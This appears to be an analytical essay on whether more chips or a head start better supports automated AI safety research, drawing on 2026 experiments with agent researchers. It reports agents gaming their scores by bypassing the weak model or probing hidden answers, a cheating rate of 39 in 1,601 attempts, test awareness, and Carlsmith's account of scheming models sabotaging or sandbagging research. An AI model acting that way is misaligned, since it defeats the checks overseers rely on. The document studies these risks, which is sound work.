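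Having more chips is therefore a more dependable way to run more automated safety researchers than having a better model, especially when the researchers need to run large experiments. A better model can still help more than having ten times as many chips if the other developer's model can't do the research at all.

### What else needs the chips

Developers would have to take the chips for safety researchers from other work. Dean's forecast includes a guess at how the leading AI company divides its compute:

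| Use | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean describes these shares as exploratory, and later evidence suggests he gave too much to training runs and too little to experiments. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI's final training runs took less than a tenth of its research and development spending. Dean holds the 2027 share for running AI researchers at 6% because additional researchers would be short of compute for experiments, and that point is still useful. OpenAI made a similar observation in September 2026, when it called compute a limit on research that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

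Dean assumes safety takes 3% of the compute used for experiments, training data and AI researchers, which comes to about 0.9% of the company's total in 2026 and 1.9% at the end of 2027. Because the company's stock of chips grows so much in his forecast, the compute for safety still rises about 90-fold from 2024, to roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents. A developer with a rapidly growing stock can thus give safety far more compute without making it a higher priority.

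Anthropic's actual share is larger. The company began reporting how it allocates compute in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true share may be higher. That week may also be unrepresentative. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, relays the company's warning that some safety research takes a lot of time but little compute.

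News reports disagree about what another figure from the same week means. Soni and Raj write that safety took 12% of the compute used in research carried out by AI, which would mean that Anthropic's agents use twice as large a share of their compute for safety as the company does overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that research carried out by AI took 12% of all the compute for research and development, in which case the figure is unrelated to safety.

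Paying customers are the most expensive users to take chips from. The figures in Anthropic's prospectus imply revenue of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, while serving customers used at most $2.4 billion of compute. Each dollar of that compute therefore brought in at least $6.70 on average. A company that moved those chips to safety research would lose money it needs to pay for chips the following year. It also couldn't count on having idle chips, because demand for AI is growing faster than capacity.

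Automated safety researchers also need supervision, which uses more compute. Dean guesses that a company would check half of what its agents read and write, using a model that costs a tenth as much to run. This would add about 5% to the cost of the agents. Anthropic already screens every action its agents take on its internal platform, and in August its monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000.

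### What a pause would free

Pausing a large training run would free only a small part of a developer's research compute. If final training runs take the same share of research compute at Anthropic as at OpenAI, cancelling them and giving all the chips to safety would raise safety's share at Anthropic from 6% to about 16%. Most of the remaining compute goes to other capability research, including experiments, so a developer that stopped that too would free far more.

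The table combines Anthropic's July figure with its spending in the first half of 2026, when at least 73% of its compute bill went to research and development. The multiples are rough because the figures cover different periods and one comes from another company.

| What the developer gives up | Safety's share of all compute | Multiple of the present amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4% | 1 |
| Final training runs | 11% | 2.6 |
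| All capability research, including training | 73% | 17 |
| Capability research and customers | 100% | 23 |

Ending capability research would give safety research about 17 times as much compute. Turning away every customer as well would raise this only to 23 times and eliminate nearly all the company's revenue. A developer that wanted many more safety researchers would therefore do better to stop building more capable models and keep selling the ones it had. Three months of this would provide as much compute for safety as four years at the July rate. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if developers agree to slow down together.

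During a pause, the automated researchers would also stop getting more capable, because the developer could use only the models it had when the pause began. It could still make those models need less compute to run. Finnveden cites modeling in which such improvements yield between 10 and 1,000 times as many researcher-hours, as long as they don't make the AI more dangerous. The developer could also keep buying chips while its revenue lasted.

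A government could assemble more chips than any one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States has about 72% of the total, roughly five to seven times as much as OpenAI. But other businesses already use most of those chips, and some of the chips could not run a leading model well. The government would also have to copy the model's weights to many more data centers, which would make the weights easier to steal.

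## Whether more automated safety researchers produce more safety

A company that moved its chips from capability research to safety could run many more automated safety researchers. This would make its systems safer only if those agents can do the research and many of them achieve much more than a few. Experiments in 2026 show that agents can already do some kinds of safety research well, but nobody seems to have measured how their output grows with their number.

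### Problems with a score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it in parallel. A model with half a billion parameters labelled training examples, such as which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it made many mistakes. The agents had to find ways to train a model eight times larger on those labels without passing on the mistakes. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

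PGR = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak model's result).

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, and their 800 hours of work cost Anthropic about $18,000. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so some of the gain may have come from fitting the test.

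The agents' methods did less well on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming problems. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task, the result improved by half a point, which could have been noise. They tested only one method this way and suspect that they applied it badly, but the agents' success on small models had not yet made a commercial model safer.

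The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the weak model. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries but had not predicted any of these tricks.

### Ten faults and 28 human researchers

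Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten faults that models already have, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received the model's scores on several safety tests, and tried again.

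The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one other test secret from them. For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model's result on that test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

These improvements were far from complete. In the sycophancy runs for which Chen and colleagues give figures, a full team closed 23 to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The models may also have become less useful, since their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues counted capability as preserved because these drops were within the margin of error, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

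For comparison, 28 human safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, after up to eight hours' work. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the scores, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also made a fairer comparison, between agents that started from a human idea and agents that chose their own direction, and found similar results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

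Developers would most like to use their current model to make the next one safe. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise this score, so the result probably overstates how well its method works.

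### Problems without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about how developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles what a model learned from. For each question, agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission and scored it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

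The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and presented what was left as negative findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

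More compute would probably not have saved these projects, since both ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. But in a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the money in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had little left to finish the paper. Kirgis and colleagues judged the result similarly poor.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon get out of control. But both this study and Anthropic's August study used Opus 4.8, so the contrast between them is better explained by the task than by the model. An agent can recover from poor judgement by trying again if it has a reliable score. Otherwise, it has to recognise for itself that its idea is bad.

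Agents inside AI companies still need help too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That share leaves out failed tasks, and it may overstate how much help the newest agents need. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its counts of agent activity suggest. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

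### Why ten times the researchers do less than ten times the work

Some steps have to follow one another. If a share *s* of a project must happen in order and *n* researchers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish it faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*).

If a fifth of the work must be done in sequence, ten researchers are 3.6 times as fast as one, and a thousand are still less than five times as fast. Waiting for results is often the slowest step. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious faults may appear only when an AI system works for days, so researchers would need long experiments to find them. If each experiment takes three days and its result determines the next, a developer can run only about 60 in a row in six months, however many chips it has. Ten times the chips would only let it run ten such series at once.

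Researchers also duplicate each other's work. If ten agents each choose at random from 100 equally good ideas, they will try between nine and ten different ones on average, but a hundred agents will try only about 63. Copies of one model will try fewer because they tend to choose the same ideas. When Wen and colleagues let their nine agents choose where to start, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and reached less than three times the human result, while agents given different starting points reached more than four times the human result. Vague suggestions about where to start were enough, and a fixed sequence of steps made the agents less effective.

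Chen and colleagues' evidence on duplication is less clear. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, but across the ten faults the researchers found no link between the variety of ideas and the scores. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either. When the agents could no longer read each other's results, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%. Sharing results may therefore matter more than making agents differ, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

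Agents and their experiments compete for the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI developers are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. On that view, a developer should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than its best people's. This is a good argument where staff already have more promising ideas than they can test. But in safety research, Wen and colleagues say, there are many more promising directions than people to pursue them. The first automated researchers would fill that gap, but later ones would have to wait for chips.

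Human review may be the tightest limit. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second. They would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people working full-time could read about 100 million words, a ten-thousandth as much. At a more ordinary 50 tokens a second, the agents would still write several hundred times as much as the people could read.

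Reviewers don't have to read everything the agents write. In Anthropic's August study, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result, and a second model checked the paper against the code. But someone still has to judge the important papers, and each of Kirgis and colleagues' reviews took an expert days. At two working days each, 1,000 papers would take one person almost nine years. A developer with ten times the agents would need ten times the reviewers, or would have to trust AI to do more of the reviewing.

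### How large the penalty is

A simple formula combines these limits. If *N* researchers work at once, their output is

output = *N*^λ.

At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and at λ = 0 additional researchers contribute nothing.

| λ | Output of 10 times the researchers | Output of 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 25 times |

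There seems to be no published estimate of λ for safety research. Inference Magazine quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", which implies a value of 0.7 for compute. More compute also allows larger and more numerous experiments, so the value for researchers alone should be lower. AI Futures' figure of 25 times the progress from a thousand times the researchers implies about 0.47, which is probably also too high for numbers alone because the added researchers are better. Both figures concern capabilities research, and neither is a measurement.

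The Anthropic studies can't supply a value for λ because they didn't compare teams of different sizes on the same problem. Such an experiment would be affordable. At Wen and colleagues' cost of $22 an hour for each agent, running teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents for 100 hours each would cost about $250,000 in total. The estimate would apply only to problems with a score, though, and λ is probably lower where people have to judge the results.

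### Six months or ten times the chips

Suppose a rival's automated safety researchers do one unit of work a month. A leader with *R* times the rival's chips runs *R* times as many agents, with experiments to match, and spends its whole lead of *T* months on safety. Before the rival catches up, it does

*T* × *R*^λ units of work.

| Leader | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead, equal chips | 6 | 6 | 6 |
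| Level, ten times the chips | 2 a month, no head start | 3.2 a month, no head start | 5 a month, no head start |
| Six months ahead, ten times the chips | 12 | 19 | 30 |

At λ = 0.5, the leader with ten times the chips and no head start needs only two months to do six units of work. But its rival has an equally capable model during those two months and may be using it to build a better one. Unlike extra chips, which add labour, a lead in models gives the leader time before anyone else has the dangerous system. The leader can use that time for steps that more agents can't speed up much, such as long experiments and careful review.

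The parallelization penalty also doesn't apply to time. A leader that is six months ahead does a sixth more work if its lead grows by one month. To get the same increase from chips at λ = 0.5, it would need 36% more of them. However, a leader can't buy extra months the way it can buy chips, and the measured lags between competitors are mostly four to eight months.

The comparison assumes that all agents are equally good, which may be its most important simplification. If only the leader's model can do open-ended research, its six-month lead is worth far more than six units, because the rival's agents would do none of that research in the meantime. If no model can do open-ended research, ten times the chips would produce ten times as many papers like the ones that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected.

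### What Carlsmith thinks has to go right

Carlsmith is hopeful about automating safety research. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (short for "minimum viable product"), an AI system that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could itself do the research. Once built, the alignment MVP could help with the remaining work of making superintelligence safe. For this to work, people must be able to evaluate the research, the AI must not be working against them, and someone must provide enough resources.

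Some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others. A single number can measure progress on some problems, as in Anthropic's studies. Other research is like ordinary science, where experts judge whether an experiment was well designed and test its conclusions with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at this, and Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers easily recognised bad papers, so the agents in that study failed because they lacked ability. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as deciding whether the overall argument that a system is safe holds up. People can check such an argument only by thinking and debating, and they often still disagree afterwards.

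Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental safety research first and use it to develop better ways to check conceptual safety research. Automated researchers could, for example, test ways for one AI to help people criticise another's work, or study what happens inside a model as it reasons. Anthropic similarly hopes that weak-to-strong supervision might one day train agents to judge research that has no score. The plan depends on methods that work on checkable problems also working on uncheckable ones. In Anthropic's study, the agents' methods didn't always transfer even from one checkable problem to another.

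Carlsmith uses "scheming" to describe an AI pretending to cooperate while it seeks power for itself. Such an AI could sabotage safety research or hold back its best work. More copies would not help, since every copy of a scheming model might do the same, including the copies that review the research. Carlsmith suggests that developers could use models that don't scheme, which he thinks may include early automated researchers if they resemble today's systems. They could also detect scheming and train it away, or use a scheming model only for work they can check very thoroughly. He calls this last option very dangerous and would use it only briefly, if at all.

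In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was mild, such as rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about an AI that tries hard to hide its cheating.

A lead in chips supplies only part of what automated safety research needs. Carlsmith also lists data, staff, money, time and the tedious work of adapting AI to a particular job. He thinks slowing capability research would remain extremely important even with good automated safety researchers, because rushing safety research while AI rapidly improves itself would be very dangerous.

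### The case for starting now

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that developers should not wait for such a system. He distinguishes between automating procedures that people have already designed and automating research itself, including coming up with ideas. When he wrote, he thought many procedures were ready to be automated, but he was much more sceptical that AI could do research by itself. The experiments of 2026 broadly support his view, although Anthropic's agents have since come up with useful methods of their own on tasks where their results were scored.

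Hobbhahn wants developers to prepare these procedures in advance so they can plug in each new model the day it is ready. One example is monitoring, in which one model watches another for dangerous actions. Before a new monitor model arrives, the developer builds tests for whether it hides its abilities and whether it would collude with the model it is meant to watch. If the new model passes, it can start work at once, and each generation of models helps make the next one safer.

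Some preparation takes months or years no matter how capable the AI is. Hobbhahn mentions physical security, habits within a company, and persuading its managers to give safety research a share of the training compute that every other team also wants. He expects future AI to redo most of the preparatory work better, but he still wants to start early.

Preparation could help a leader with a short lead as much as a large increase in chips would. Suppose the lead is six months, and setting up the tests and agents takes three of them. Doing this beforehand would double the time left for research. At λ = 0.5, the leader would need four times as many chips to gain as much.

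Hobbhahn also asks which safety methods would predictably produce more safety if a developer spent $1 billion of compute on them. Anyone who counts on a lead in chips needs an answer. He expects some methods to give one-off gains from a clever insight, which more compute would not increase. He is more hopeful about training a monitor against a model that keeps finding new ways to get past it, and about running thousands of agents that look for weaknesses in a system. These jobs are also easy to divide, so the parallelization penalty should be smaller for them than for a long chain of experiments.

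### Whether the same chips would speed up capability research more

Agents that can do safety research can usually do capability research too. Lermen argues that automation will help capability research much more, because capability research has clear measures of success, such as whether a program runs or an answer is correct. Qualities such as honesty are harder to define and measure, and a model may behave well only because it detects a test. Researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos Preview found signs of test awareness in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned being tested in only about 1%. Safety researchers also have to answer questions that capability researchers can ignore, such as what a system should do when the people instructing it disagree.

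Automation could therefore make the world less safe even if it speeds up safety research. Suppose a dangerous system is 24 months away and the work needed to make it safe will take 20, so the work finishes in time. If automated researchers make capability research five times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the system arrives in 4.8 months but the safety work takes 6.7, so it finishes almost two months too late.

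Carlsmith replies that poor evaluation slows capability research too. Agents already cheat on programming tasks, and companies that want AI to develop drugs or plan a business have strong reasons to make its work easier to check. Much of what they learn should also help safety research. But he concedes that better ways to check AI's work could come too late if capability research speeds up first, and that conceptual safety research may be harder to check than any of these tasks. Chen and colleagues, whose results are among the best evidence for automation, also think safety may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get.

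Another reply is that developers choose what their agents work on. If the developer in the example used them only for safety, the safety work would still take 6.7 months, but the dangerous system would be 24 months away. Restricting one kind of capability work is not enough to achieve this, as OpenAI found in August 2026. After it tightened security around its Astra model, the number of chips used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. To turn a lead in chips into safety, a developer would have to reserve the chips for safety research before other teams claim them, and its rivals could still use theirs for capability work.
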